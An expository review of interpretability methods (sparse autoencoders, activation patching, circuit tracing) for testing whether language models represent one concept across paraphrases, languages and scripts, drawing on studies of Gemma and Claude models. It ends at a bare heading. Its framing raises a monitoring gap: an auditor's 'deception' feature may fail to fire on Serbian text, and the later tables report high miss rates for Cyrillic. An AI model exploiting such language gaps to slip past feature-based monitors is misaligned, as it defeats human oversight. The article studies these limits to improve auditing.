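# Testing whether a language model represents the same concept across different wordings: sparse autoencoders, activation patching and circuit tracing

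## What it means for a model to hold one concept under two wordings

A large language model is a neural network that learns from a large body of text to predict what comes next. Given "The opposite of 'small' is", a good model continues with "big" or "large". Given "Le contraire de 'petit' est", it continues with "grand". The model could be representing "small" and "petit" as the same internal concept and finding the opposite from there, or it could have learned the English pair and the French pair separately. We can't tell which from the answers alone.

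Interpretability research, the study of how neural networks work internally, has three tools for investigating whether a model holds one concept under two wordings: sparse autoencoders, activation patching and circuit tracing. The question matters in practice. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, imagines an auditor who monitors a model using a component labelled "deception". If that component responds mainly to English, the auditor could miss the same deception in Serbian and would have no way of knowing this from the label. Here, "rewording" means any change of surface form intended to keep the meaning, including paraphrase, translation, a change of script or a new sentence template.

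### Inside a transformer

Most of today's language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that is often thousands long. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention moves information from earlier positions to later ones, and then a small neural network called a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, processes each position's vector separately. Both add their results to the vector already there, so each position carries a running total, called the residual stream, that every layer reads from and adds to. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final token into a probability for each possible next token, so anything it has computed about smallness or opposites must have reached that position by then to affect the prediction.

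A model's activations are the numbers it computes while reading an input. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) reported that in large language models, a neuron (a single unit of an MLP) seems to rarely represent just one concept. For example, one neuron may respond to city names, date formats, programming tokens and proper names, according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning. A widely held explanation is superposition, in which a network with more concepts to encode than dimensions gives them overlapping directions.

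*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives the example of three colours represented in two dimensions. A plane has only two perpendicular directions, so the colours are represented by three arrows of length 1, at 120 degrees to one another. Projecting the state onto a colour's arrow gives the score for that colour. Pure red scores 1 for red and −1/2 for both green and blue, and a unit that sets negative numbers to zero removes the two false readings. If red and green are present together, each scores only 1/2. This interference gets worse as more concepts share the space, so the scheme depends on few of them being present in any one text.

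Superposition makes it hard to compare wordings by looking at individual neurons. A neuron that is active on both the English and the French question may be responding to smallness in one and to the quotation marks in the other. A concept that both questions share may also not correspond to any single neuron.

### The three tools

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to express activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Each feature is one unit of that dictionary and is inactive on most inputs. Its label is usually a short description written by another language model after reading the texts that activate the feature most. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish a feature, which is a number, from a concept, which is a characteristic that a text has or lacks. Whether a feature tracks a particular concept has to be tested.

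Activation patching copies activations from a run on one prompt into a run on another. The researcher then observes how the output changes.

Circuit tracing looks for the steps between a prompt and the model's answer. A circuit is a set of components in the model, and the connections between them, that researchers credit with a behaviour. The AI company Anthropic's version of the method uses a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), a dictionary of features trained to imitate the model's MLP layers. Researchers use the CLT to draw an attribution graph, which shows which features influenced each other and the answer for one prompt. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku answers the opposite-of-small question in English, French and Chinese.

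### Four claims

"The model has one concept of smallness for both languages" can mean at least four things, and it is easy to run them together. From weaker to stronger:

- Readout: a decoder can read the same information from the activations under both wordings.
- Shared feature: the same feature is active under both wordings.
- Interchange: the internal state from one wording can replace the other's, and the model carries on as it should.
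- Shared computation: the same later steps use that state on the way to the answer.

The usual decoder for a readout is a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a property from activations. Suppose one probe learns to tell "small" prompts from "hot" prompts in English, and another does the same in French. Both will probably succeed, but this is weak evidence that the model shares a concept across the two languages, because the French probe may only have learned to recognize the token "petit". *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, an introduction to the method, raises the general concern that a probe may learn the task itself without revealing anything about the representation. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) partly addresses this by counting only the information that activations hold beyond a baseline, such as the identity of the word. A stricter test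 for rewordings is to train the probe on English alone and apply it to French unchanged.

A shared feature is less likely to arise by accident, because the SAE learned its dictionary without labels for smallness or translation. But a feature can be active without contributing much to the answer. Lindsey and colleagues counted 27 features in the parts of their graphs that they treated as multilingual. Twenty of these were active on all three prompts, but only ten appeared in all three attribution graphs after the researchers removed whatever contributed little to the answer. So, as far as the graphs show, about half of the features that were active in every language contributed little to at least one of the answers.

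An interchange test is more informative when the two prompts have answers with different meanings. One such test copies the state from the English prompt "The opposite of 'hot' is" into the French run that asks for the opposite of "petit" (small). If the answer changes from "grand" (big) to "froid" (cold), the English state has carried its content into the French computation without changing the language of the answer. Copying the state from the English "small" prompt instead would prove very little, because the French run would answer "grand" even if the copied state had no effect.

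Even so, two runs can pass through the same state and then compute the answer differently. The English run might use a general notion of largeness while the French run falls back on a memorised pair, petit and grand. Shared computation requires the later steps to match too. In its plain-language account of the Claude result, Anthropic claims that the same core features for smallness and oppositeness trigger a concept of largeness, which the model then expresses in the language of the question. The count of ten in 27 suggests that this claim holds better for the outline of the computation than for its details.

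The claims are listed in order of strength, but a stronger claim does not strictly imply every weaker one. A state could transfer between English and French even if no single feature is active in both, for instance if the SAE has split smallness into an English feature and a French feature that point in nearly the same direction.

### Misses and false matches

A candidate for the shared concept can fail in two ways. It can miss a valid rewording, as when a feature for smallness fires on "small" but not on "petit". It can also produce a false match by responding to text that only looks similar, as when a candidate for the antonym concept responds to "The opposite side of the small street is", which doesn't call for an antonym.

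False matches are easy to overlook because a method that relies on surface form is often right. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) describes an imaginary English–French translator that sorts words by the pairs of letters they contain. The word "kitty" is new to it, but shares *ki*, *it* and *tt* with "kitten", so the translator correctly outputs "chaton". It would also output "chaton" for "kitchen", which shares *ki*, *it* and *en* with "kitten". A test set that included "kitty" but not "kitchen" would make the translator appear to represent the concept of a cat.

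Azaria and Mitchell trained probes to tell from a model's activations whether a sentence was true, and the probes scored well. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Herrmann and Levinstein recount how they then tried the probes on negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", which look almost the same as the originals but have the opposite truth value. On a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, about what guessing would give. It fell even when the probes had trained on some other negated sentences.

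A test therefore needs both reworded pairs and unrelated pairs. A feature that is always active would get a perfect score on reworded pairs alone, and a feature that never fires would get one on unrelated pairs alone. The unrelated texts also have to resemble the reworded ones on the surface. If the unrelated text were a long news item, a feature that responds to any short sentence containing a quoted word would fire on both questions about the opposite of "small" but not on the news item, so it would look like a feature for smallness.

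Karne's design is one way to do the matching. It starts from 300 professionally translated sentences and gives each one a paraphrase and an unrelated partner in the same language and script, within three words of the same length. Karne compares an English sentence with a Russian paraphrase of it, and compares the same English sentence with an unrelated Russian one as a control. The control shows what score the measurement gives when the two sentences share no concept. *One Language, Two Scripts* (2026) had used similar unrelated pairs a few months earlier, on 30 sentences.

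Random partners match the translation only in length, language and script. The translation also keeps the original's names, numbers and much of its sentence structure, so a score above the control could partly reflect those similarities. Near-copies with a different meaning, like the negated sentences, are a harder test but take more work to write.

### What each kind of rewording leaves uncontrolled

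Every paraphrase shifts emphasis, and some also change the meaning. For example, replacing "small" with "little" makes "much" a reasonable opposite. Checking the paraphrases helps, but it takes work. Karne had a language model write them, filtered them with an automatic measure of similarity in meaning, and then asked two native speakers per language whether each one kept the meaning and read naturally. The speakers accepted 96.0% of the English paraphrases without correction, 90.7% of the Russian ones, and only 70.7% of the Serbian ones. The corrections were typically one to three words, but the two Serbian speakers agreed with each other only moderately. Without these checks, some apparent misses in Serbian might have been due to faulty paraphrases.

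Translation replaces nearly all the tokens and often changes how many there are. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the French "contraire" is split into several tokens, so the model has to reassemble the word before using it. Translation also changes how familiar the text is to the model. According to figures Karne cites for Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, English is the main language of roughly 40–45% of recent pages, Russian of about 6–7%, and Serbian of about 0.2–0.27%. Failing to find a concept in Serbian text may therefore reflect sparse training data more than how the model organises concepts. Translations also don't match perfectly in meaning. The French "petit" means "small" but also "short" when describing a person, and "grand" means "big" but also "tall".

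Serbian provides a cleaner contrast because its speakers write it in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, and a fixed rule converts one into the other without loss. Changing the script leaves the language, wording and meaning the same. Romanising a language that people normally write in another script is a poorer substitute, as Karne points out, because the result is unfamiliar as well as differently spelled. Tokens and frequency still differ between the two Serbian scripts, with usage at about 70% Latin and 30% Cyrillic by one estimate.

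New templates keep the key words but change their order, which can change the information available at each word, because a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. In "The opposite of 'small' is", the vector at "small" can contain the information that the sentence is about opposites, but in "'Small' is the opposite of" it cannot, because "opposite" comes later. A difference between the two vectors therefore need not mean that the model has two concepts of smallness.

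### When a state counts as a representation

Machine-learning researchers often call any internal activation a representation, which makes it trivially true that a model represents smallness. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) applies a stricter standard, with three criteria adapted from the philosophy of cognitive science.

Information comes first: the activations have to tell an observer something about the property. Harding measures this as mutual information,

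$$I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h),$$

where $H(Z)$ is the uncertainty about the property $Z$ before anyone looks at the activations $h$, and $H(Z \mid h)$ is what remains afterwards. If half the prompts are about "small" and half about "hot", the starting uncertainty is one bit. Activations that settle the matter carry that one bit, and irrelevant ones carry none. A probe that predicts the property well on fresh examples shows that the quantity is above some threshold.

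Use requires that the system rely on this information for its task. To test this, Harding proposes altering the activations so that every plausible probe becomes less certain about the property, without otherwise changing them, and checking whether the output gets worse. The hard part is avoiding other changes, since one vector carries information about many properties at once.

A state can misrepresent something only if it can be wrong. Patching the state for "hot" into a prompt that asks for the opposite of "petit" would give an example if the model answered "froid", because the state would stand for heat while the text asks about size. A readout or an active feature is therefore evidence only that the state carries information about the concept. Testing whether the model uses that information, and whether the state can misrepresent, requires an intervention.

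Philosophers dispute parts of this. Yetman would drop the misrepresentation criterion because a representation can succeed without being accurate. For example, a map of Toronto that gets only the highways right works perfectly well for a driver who stays on them. Yetman also objects that Harding ties each representation to a particular task, when a representation should explain behaviour across many. This second objection has some force for rewordings, because Harding defines a task by its set of inputs. If the inputs are all English, a state can meet every criterion and still be useless in French. Even with French inputs included, a model with two unrelated codes, one for each language, can meet the criteria, because a single probe can learn both.

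Herrmann and Levinstein propose that an internal state must meet four conditions to count as a belief, which are accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Stability under rephrasing falls under coherence, since a researcher should extract the same belief from two sentences that mean the same thing. Uniformity means that one decoding scheme works across subject domains, for cities as well as for numbers. A model that stored truth along a single direction but flipped the sign from one subject to another would not meet this condition. Herrmann and Levinstein wrote these conditions for beliefs and see no counterpart to coherence and uniformity for linguistic properties in general, so applying them to a concept like smallness is an extension, though a natural one. Applied to wordings instead of subjects, uniformity means that whatever decodes smallness in English also decodes it in French without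 adjustment. Both conditions come in degrees, and how uniform a model looks depends on the decoder, so the failure of a simple probe doesn't rule out a common code.

A miss is also open to interpretation. If a feature for smallness does not activate on French slang for "small", one could say that the model has the general concept and misapplied it, or that it has a narrower concept and applied it correctly. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, discuss the same choice for a network that almost carries out a simple algorithm, since there may always be a slightly different algorithm that it carries out perfectly. They suggest that one reason to prefer the simple description is that it may predict better. By that standard, scattered misses look like errors in applying a general concept, while misses concentrated in one language or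 script are a reason to credit the model with a narrower one.

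## Measuring how many features two wordings share

The most direct way to compare two wordings inside a model is to count the features that are active on both. Karne did this for English, Russian and Serbian, and Anthropic did it for English, French and Chinese. The count is easy to compute but harder to interpret, partly because it depends on how the sparse autoencoder turns activations into features.

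### How an SAE produces a list of features

An SAE starts from the vector $\mathbf{x}$ at one token in one layer of the model. Its first half, the encoder, computes a score for every feature in the dictionary:

$$z_i = \mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i.$$

Here $\mathbf{w}_i$ is a direction the SAE has learned for feature $i$, and $b_i$ is a learned offset. The score $z_i$ is high when the model's activations point in that direction. An activation rule then turns the scores into feature activations $f_i$, most of which should be zero. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) used the simplest rule, ReLU, which replaces negative scores with zero, so $f_i = \max(0, z_i)$.

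The second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild the original vector from the active features alone. Each feature has an output direction $\mathbf{d}_i$, and the decoder adds these up in proportion to the activations:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i.$$

Training adjusts all the directions and offsets to make the following loss as small as possible, on average over many tokens:

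$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \lVert \mathbf{d}_i \rVert.$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises the total amount of activation, which pushes most features to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. The second term includes the length $\lVert \mathbf{d}_i \rVert$ because otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by halving every activation and doubling every output direction.

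Neither term in the SAE's loss measures meaning, and the loss doesn't require one feature per concept. An SAE with spare capacity may even reach a lower loss by learning one feature for smallness in English and another for smallness in French. Each text still activates only one of them, and each feature's direction can fit its own language slightly more closely.

Other activation rules select active features differently. JumpReLU, the rule in the dictionaries Karne used, gives each feature its own learned threshold and sets any score below it to zero. TopK keeps only the $k$ highest scores, and a ReLU then removes any of these that are negative. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* that a feature can drop out of a TopK list because other features' scores have risen above its own. Suppose a question about the opposite of "small" gives scores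 of 5 for smallness, 2 for opposites and 0.5 for quotation marks, and $k$ is 2. Smallness and opposites are active. If a rewording with more quotation marks raises the quotation-mark score to 2.5, opposites drops off the list even though its own score is still 2. With JumpReLU and a threshold of 1 for each feature, it would have stayed active.

### From examples to counts

Researchers first reported shared features as individual examples. In 2024 Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features, on the middle layer of Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. They found many features that responded to the same concept in several languages, and some that also responded to it in images. A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge was active on pictures of the bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text. These examples show that some features are shared across languages,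 but they don't show what share of a text's features are. Templeton and colleagues also found it hard to measure how reliably a feature activates on text that fits its description.

Jaccard overlap gives a number for a whole text at once. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of features active on two texts,

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|},$$

which is the number of features active on both, divided by the number active on at least one. It runs from 0 for no shared features to 1 for identical sets.

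Suppose each text has 15 active features. If they share 8, there are 22 different features (15 + 15 − 8), and the overlap is 8/22, or 0.36. At this size, an overlap of 0.39 means about 8 shared features, and an overlap of 0.13 means about 3. Texts that share 10 of their 15 features score only 0.50, so the score can look low even when texts have a lot in common. Unequal set sizes also limit the score. If one text has 10 active features and the other has 20, the score cannot exceed 0.50, even if all 10 are among the 20.

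Even unrelated texts share some features. If every text activated 15 features at random from a dictionary of 16,384, two texts would share a feature only about once in 73 comparisons. Karne's comparisons of unrelated texts show that real texts share more. This is presumably because some features respond to things most texts have in common, such as ordinary prose or the end of a sentence.

### Changing one property at a time

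Karne's 300 sentences come from the translation benchmark FLORES+, in roughly equal parts from news, educational and travel writing. Each sentence has a paraphrase and an unrelated partner, and all three appear in English, Russian and both Serbian scripts, making 3,600 texts. Karne ran the texts through Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight model from Google, and recorded which of 16,384 features were active at the final token in each of the model's 62 layers. At layer 31, for example, a text activated 22.4 features on average.

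The comparisons change script, wording or language separately, then all three together. The table gives Karne's mean overlaps across all layers, and the last column applies them to the example of 15 active features per text.

| What differs | Texts compared | Mean overlap | Shared features out of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script | A Serbian sentence in Cyrillic and in Latin letters | 0.73 | about 13 |
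| Wording | An English sentence and its English paraphrase | 0.63 | about 12 |
| Language | The same sentence in Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic | 0.50 | 10 |
| Script, wording and language | An English sentence and its Russian paraphrase | 0.39 | about 8 |
| All of these and meaning | An English sentence and an unrelated Russian one | 0.13 | about 3 |

The last two rows give the strongest evidence. Both compare English with Russian, so the rise in overlap from 0.13 to 0.39 comes from what the paraphrase has in common with the original. In the lower-middle layers, the overlap for the Russian paraphrase peaks at 0.57, or about 11 features out of 15. Many of the features the SAE finds in an English sentence are therefore also active in the paraphrase, even though the script, language and wording have all changed.

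The other comparisons have different reference points. For script, the baseline is a Serbian sentence and an unrelated Russian one, which share only the Cyrillic alphabet. This pair shows how much overlap a shared alphabet produces alone, and 0.73 is far above that amount. For language, the baseline is two unrelated Serbian sentences, one in Cyrillic and one in Latin letters, which share only their language. For wording, Karne uses no unrelated pair and measures the loss from 1.0, the score of a sentence compared with itself.

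The ranking of script, wording and language is less certain than the gap for meaning. The script comparison is in Serbian and the wording comparison is in English, so part of the difference between 0.73 and 0.63 could come from the languages. Serbian and Russian are closely related, so a translation into Chinese might well score below 0.50. The language comparison also changes the words. Karne's pilot, *One Language, Two Scripts*, gives some support for the order of script and wording. Across five model sizes, changing the script of a Serbian sentence left an overlap of 0.58, compared with an average of 0.54 for paraphrases within one language and script.

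Serbian text in Cyrillic also splits into about 15% more tokens than the same text in Latin letters. Karne checked whether this causes the result. Sentence pairs with a larger difference in token count had slightly lower overlap, but the difference explained only about 3% of the variation.

The paraphrases may also be a weak point. Claude Opus 4.6 paraphrased each English sentence and then translated the paraphrase into Russian and Serbian, so an error in the English could carry over into the other two languages. Two native speakers of each language judged 200 sentences each, including 100 that both judged, and corrected any paraphrase they rejected. Of the 88 Serbian corrections, 74 involved a change of meaning, which is about a quarter of all the Serbian paraphrases. Those faults don't affect the table, because its two paraphrase comparisons use only English and Russian. Only 11 English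 and 10 Russian paraphrases had problems of meaning, and Karne found no robust difference between accepted and corrected paraphrases in the main analyses.

### Layers and model size

Averaging over the 62 layers obscures how feature overlap changes with depth. The overlap between an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase drops in the first layer or two, rises to a peak in the lower-middle layers and then declines. The overlap between scripts stays high until it falls sharply near the output, and the overlap between Serbian and Russian declines through the second half of the network. English paraphrases overlap by about the same amount at every depth.

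In 2025, Anthropic found a similar pattern across the layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku, using different languages and a different kind of dictionary, the cross-layer transcoder it also uses for circuit tracing. The researchers took paragraphs on a wide range of topics, had Claude translate them into French and Chinese, and recorded every feature that was active anywhere in each version. For each paragraph, pair of languages and layer, they divided the number of features active in both versions by the number active in either. They did the same for unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages. Features near the input and output were highly specific to one language, while those in the middle layers were shared much more.

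This makes sense because the first layers have to process the tokens of a particular language and the last layers have to produce them. The middle layers can process the content in a form that isn't tied to one language. Karne is more cautious about the declines in the later layers, because the baselines for script and language stay fairly flat there.

Larger models may share more features between wordings. Claude 3.5 Haiku had more overlap between translations than a smaller model that Anthropic tested, and the difference was especially large for English–Chinese and French–Chinese, the pairs without a common alphabet. In *One Language, Two Scripts*, the overlap between the same Serbian sentence in two scripts rose from 0.50 in a model with 270 million parameters to 0.65 in one with 27 billion, while the overlap between unrelated sentences in different scripts fell from about 0.42 to about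 0.21. The gap grew from about 0.08 to about 0.44, and more than half of that growth came from the fall in overlap between unrelated sentences.

That growth is hard to attribute to the models alone. Each model has its own SAE, so some of the growth may come from differences between the SAEs, and the pilot had only 30 groups of sentences. In Karne's main study, which used 300 sentences and a different SAE setting, the baselines were nearly identical at 1, 12 and 27 billion parameters, and the order of the comparisons stayed the same. So a model with 1 billion parameters already shares features across scripts and languages, but it is less clear how much scale adds.

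### Why romanised text gives the opposite result

In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) report a result that seems to contradict the Serbian one. They romanised sentences (converted them into Latin letters) from languages such as Hindi, Russian, Chinese and Korean, and compared the features for the original and romanised text in Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. The overlap was typically below 0.3, and the overlap between romanised text and English was close to zero. Even removing the accents from romanised Hindi changed most of the features.

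The main reason for the difference is which features they counted. Verma and colleagues wanted to study features associated with particular languages, so they looked at how evenly each feature's activity was spread across languages. If $p_k$ is language $k$'s share of a feature's activity, the entropy

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

is 0 bits for a feature that is active only in Hindi and 2 bits for one that is equally active in four languages. They kept features with low entropy. A feature also had to be active in at least 98% of the examples in some language, and on at least 10% of that language's tokens.

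The selection removes features for particular topics before the comparison begins. A feature for smallness, for example, would be removed because most sentences in any language have nothing to do with size. The remaining features are active on nearly every Hindi sentence, whatever it is about, but most of them are no longer typical once the Hindi is written in Latin letters. By contrast, shuffling the words made little difference, and for languages with distinctive scripts the overlap often stayed above 0.7. So these features seem to respond more to the look of the text than to its grammar.

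Verma and colleagues conclude more broadly that models process different scripts through separate subspaces. Their overlap figures support this for features that mark a language, but don't cover features for topics or concepts. Karne counted every active feature, and in the example of 15 features per text, switching between Serbian scripts replaces two or three of them. The replaced features could include script markers like those Verma and colleagues found. Applying Verma and colleagues' method of selecting features to the two Serbian scripts would test this.

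Low overlap may also arise partly because romanised text is unfamiliar to the models. But Verma and colleagues found low overlaps even in their larger models, which translated romanised text well, so those overlaps were not simply due to an inability to process it.

Native and romanised forms also seem to be connected inside models. *RomanLens* (2025) found that romanised tokens appear in the last six or seven layers while a model completes text in a non-Roman script, which suggests that romanisation is an intermediate step between shared concepts and native-script output. This finding concerns words a model is about to write, while Verma and colleagues studied features active on text it reads. The two findings can both hold, but the *RomanLens* result makes it less likely that models separate the scripts completely.

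### What the shared features might be

An overlap score treats all features alike, so it can be high even when the one feature of interest isn't shared. Suppose the English and French questions about "small" each activate 15 features and share all but one. The overlap is 14/16, or 0.88, yet the feature that differs could be the one for smallness. This is a realistic worry because in Karne's tests of individual features, many that were active in both English and Russian were inactive on the same content in Serbian. The score can also be low when the feature of interest is shared. Two texts with an overlap of 0.13 share about three features, and smallness could be one of them.

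The shared features may also represent only part of the sentence's meaning, because the paraphrases keep the original's names. One of Karne's sentences is about Zbigniew Brzezinski's work for John F. Kennedy. Its Russian paraphrase has to mention both men, while an unrelated Russian sentence is unlikely to mention either. Features for American politics or for Kennedy would raise the overlap even if no feature represented who worked for whom.

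Jaccard overlap also ignores how strongly a feature is active, so a feature that is barely active on one text and very active on the other counts as fully shared. This matters less than it might in Karne's data, because few active features were close to their activation thresholds. At layer 31, the median active feature was at 1.67 times its threshold, and only 11.6% were within a tenth of it.

Overlap also doesn't show whether the model uses the features. *One Language, Two Scripts* acknowledges this and suggests activation patching, or switching features off, as a next step. The count also leaves out any part of the activations that the SAE doesn't capture. The SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so they may have missed up to 35%. A difference between English and French in the missing part would not lower the overlap.

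A baseline of unrelated texts controls for what any two texts have in common. Checking what the SAE would find in a model that had learned nothing requires a separate control, using a model with random weights.

### How the settings change the score

Besides reading features at the last token, Karne tried averaging over all tokens and taking the maximum. With the maximum, scores were close to 1.0 for almost everything, and with the average they varied widely from layer to layer. Only the last token cleanly separated related texts from the baselines. That is a good practical reason to use it, but the clear gap between 0.39 and 0.13 depends on this choice. A feature for smallness that is active on the word "small" but inactive by the end of the sentence would not count. Anthropic would include it, because they count features active anywhere in a paragraph. However, a long paragraph activates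 more features, which gives even unrelated paragraphs more chances to match.

The overlap also depends on the dictionary. When Karne replaced the 16,384 features with about 262,000, all the overlaps fell but kept their order and their pattern across layers. The same happened in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B with a dictionary of about 32,000 features, where the overlap between Serbian scripts averaged 0.48 instead of 0.73. The order of the comparisons is therefore more trustworthy than any single value. An overlap of 0.5 in one model and 0.7 in another also doesn't show that the second model has more unified concepts.

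Huang and colleagues measured how often a feature that was active on a text stayed active on a paraphrase. To separate the effects of dictionary size and $k$, the number of features allowed to be active, they trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, with every combination of three dictionary sizes and three values of $k$. For rare features, active on between 0.5% and 5% of tokens, the rate fell from 64.5% at $k = 32$ to 49.7% at $k = 128$. Dictionary size made almost no difference, with averages between 57.0% and 58.9% for sizes from 3,072 to 12,288.

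The losses were concentrated near the cutoff. In the SAE with the largest dictionary and the highest $k$, features just above the cutoff dropped out on 94.1% of paraphrases, and those furthest above it on 0.6%. Reconstruction improved as $k$ rose, so researchers who choose the SAE with the best reconstruction may get one whose rare features are less stable under paraphrase. Common features were much more stable. Features for specific concepts are often rare, so they could drop out while an overlap score made up largely of common features stays high.

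### Overlap as a measure of preserved meaning

Some researchers already use shared features to judge whether a paraphrase has kept its meaning. Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026), in *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, studied tests that are meant to reveal whether a model trained on a particular text. They wanted to know whether such tests still work after a developer has paraphrased the text, so they needed a way to check that the paraphrases meant the same as the originals. Their score compares SAE features from a separate model, Gemma-2B, using cosine similarity:

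$$\frac{f(s) \cdot f(\tilde{s})}{\lVert f(s) \rVert \, \lVert f(\tilde{s}) \rVert},$$

where $f(s)$ lists the activations of all features on a passage and $f(\tilde{s})$ lists those on its paraphrase. They average this over the passages of a document.

Unlike Jaccard overlap, cosine similarity accounts for the strength of each feature. Even when all the features are equally strong, the two measures can give different values. If two passages each have 15 such features and share 10, the cosine similarity is 0.67 and the Jaccard overlap is 0.50.

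Ertan and colleagues' average for paraphrases that kept names, numbers, dates and the structure of the document is also 0.67. When they removed all of these, the average fell to 0.56. The score fell, as expected, for every dataset, model and layer they report, but a drop of 0.11 seems small for texts that had lost much of what they stated. The features appear to track the general subject and style of a passage more than its particular claims. The 0.67 is also somewhat inflated, because the procedure chose among candidate paraphrases partly by this same score.

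Ertan and colleagues found no universal score threshold for preserved meaning. In Gemma-2B, paraphrases that kept their facts averaged 0.72 at layer 6, 0.67 at layer 12 and 0.73 at layer 17, and the scale also differed in other models. They advise interpreting the score relative to a particular model and layer, or averaging it over several.

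## Whether a single feature fires on every wording of its concept

Two wordings can share most of their features but differ on the one an auditor is monitoring. An auditor who monitors a single feature labelled "deception" therefore needs to know how that feature responds to changes in wording, but usually has only its label as evidence.

### How features get their labels

Researchers run a large body of text through the model to find the passages that activate a feature most, and the feature's label describes those passages. Neuronpedia, a public directory of features, hosts labels for the SAEs that Karne studied. Karne used one set of labels written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and another by Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, Neuronpedia's default. For one feature, the two labels are "Olympic athletes" and "Olympic athletes and comebacks".

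Labelling a feature from the passages on which it is most active can't show where the feature should have been active but wasn't. If a collection of text mentions smallness 990 times in English and 10 times in Serbian, a feature that is active on every English mention and no Serbian one misses only 1% of the mentions. Its top passages are all about smallness, and "smallness" is a fair label for them, but the feature doesn't detect smallness in Serbian.

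Researchers often check a feature's label by giving it to another model, which uses it to predict where the feature will be active in new text. This can reveal that the label is wrong or too broad. The new text must include Serbian for the check to show that the feature doesn't fire on Serbian wordings of the concept.

### Karne's test of labelled features

Karne tested whether labelled features stay active on the same sentence in other languages and scripts. The test included only features that were active on both the English original of a sentence and its Russian paraphrase. These differ in script, language and wording, so a feature that is active on both probably responds to something in the content. Karne then used a language model to discard labels that described spelling, script, formatting or a particular language, which removed about a third of the Sonnet labels.

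Each qualifying feature, paired with a sentence on which it qualified, makes one test case. For a given layer and a given version of the sentences, such as Serbian in Cyrillic, the miss rate is

$$\text{miss rate} = \frac{\text{cases in which the feature is inactive on that version}}{\text{all cases at that layer}}.$$

Layer 53 has 1,392 cases from 555 features, so a miss rate of 34.6% means about 480 misses.

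Karne ran the test at the four layers for which Neuronpedia provides labels:

| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic | Cyrillic rate ÷ Latin rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% | 1.02 |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% | 1.11 |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% | 1.17 |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% | 1.35 |

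At layer 16, features miss the Cyrillic and Latin versions of the Serbian text about equally often. By layer 53, they miss the Cyrillic version about a third more often, although the two differ only in their letters. Over the same layers, the miss rate for English paraphrases halves. Using Serbian paraphrases instead of the originals changes the rates by only one to three percentage points, so the results don't depend much on the particular wording of the Serbian sentences. The ratios of Cyrillic to Latin miss rates are nearly the same with the Gemini labels.

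Smaller models in the same family show a similar pattern. In the deepest layer that Karne tested in the 12-billion-parameter model, the miss rate was 10.0% for English paraphrases and 32.6% for Serbian, averaged over the two scripts. In the 1-billion-parameter model the corresponding rates were 5.9% and 53.8%.

Karne suggests that features are most reliable on the forms of text that a model saw most in training. The miss rates fit this, rising from English to Russian, then Serbian in Latin script, then Serbian in Cyrillic. But with only four forms, other causes could produce the same order.

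The features are still useful in Serbian. At layer 53 they were active on about 65% of the Cyrillic versions, compared with about 4% of unrelated Cyrillic sentences. At layer 16 they were active on about 22% of the unrelated sentences. Features that are active on so much text are less likely to miss any given sentence, which may partly explain why the Serbian results are better in the early layers.

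### What counts as a miss

Karne's feature selection favours English and Russian. The English paraphrase shares its language with one of the two selection texts and its wording with the other, the Russian paraphrase, which was translated from it. The Serbian versions share their language with neither. Some of the gap between 7.3% and 34.6% therefore comes from the selection, and Karne treats the differences between languages as upper bounds. The comparison between the two Serbian scripts doesn't have this problem, because Karne used neither script to choose features.

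A label may also describe only part of what a feature responds to. One feature labelled "emergency preparedness" was active on the English and Russian versions of a sentence about negotiators and prisoners' demands, but not on the Cyrillic version. This counts as a miss, even though the sentence isn't about emergency preparedness. Karne checked 60 misses by hand and found that the label at least partly fitted the feature's top passages in 92% of cases, but the labelled concept was at least partly present in the missed sentence in only 58%. The miss rates therefore measure how consistently a feature responds to the same content better than they measure how often a monitor would overlook the labelled concept.

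When a feature is inactive on one wording, a related feature may be active instead. The "Olympic athletes" feature was active on a sentence about a Polish skier in English, Russian and Serbian in Latin script, but not in Serbian in Cyrillic script. A more general feature for sport might have been active there. Karne raises this possibility but did not check which features were active instead. Karne also read the features only at the last token, so a feature counted as a miss may have been active earlier in the sentence. A monitor that reads every token or follows several related features might miss the concept less often.

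### Sensitivity to new texts about the same thing

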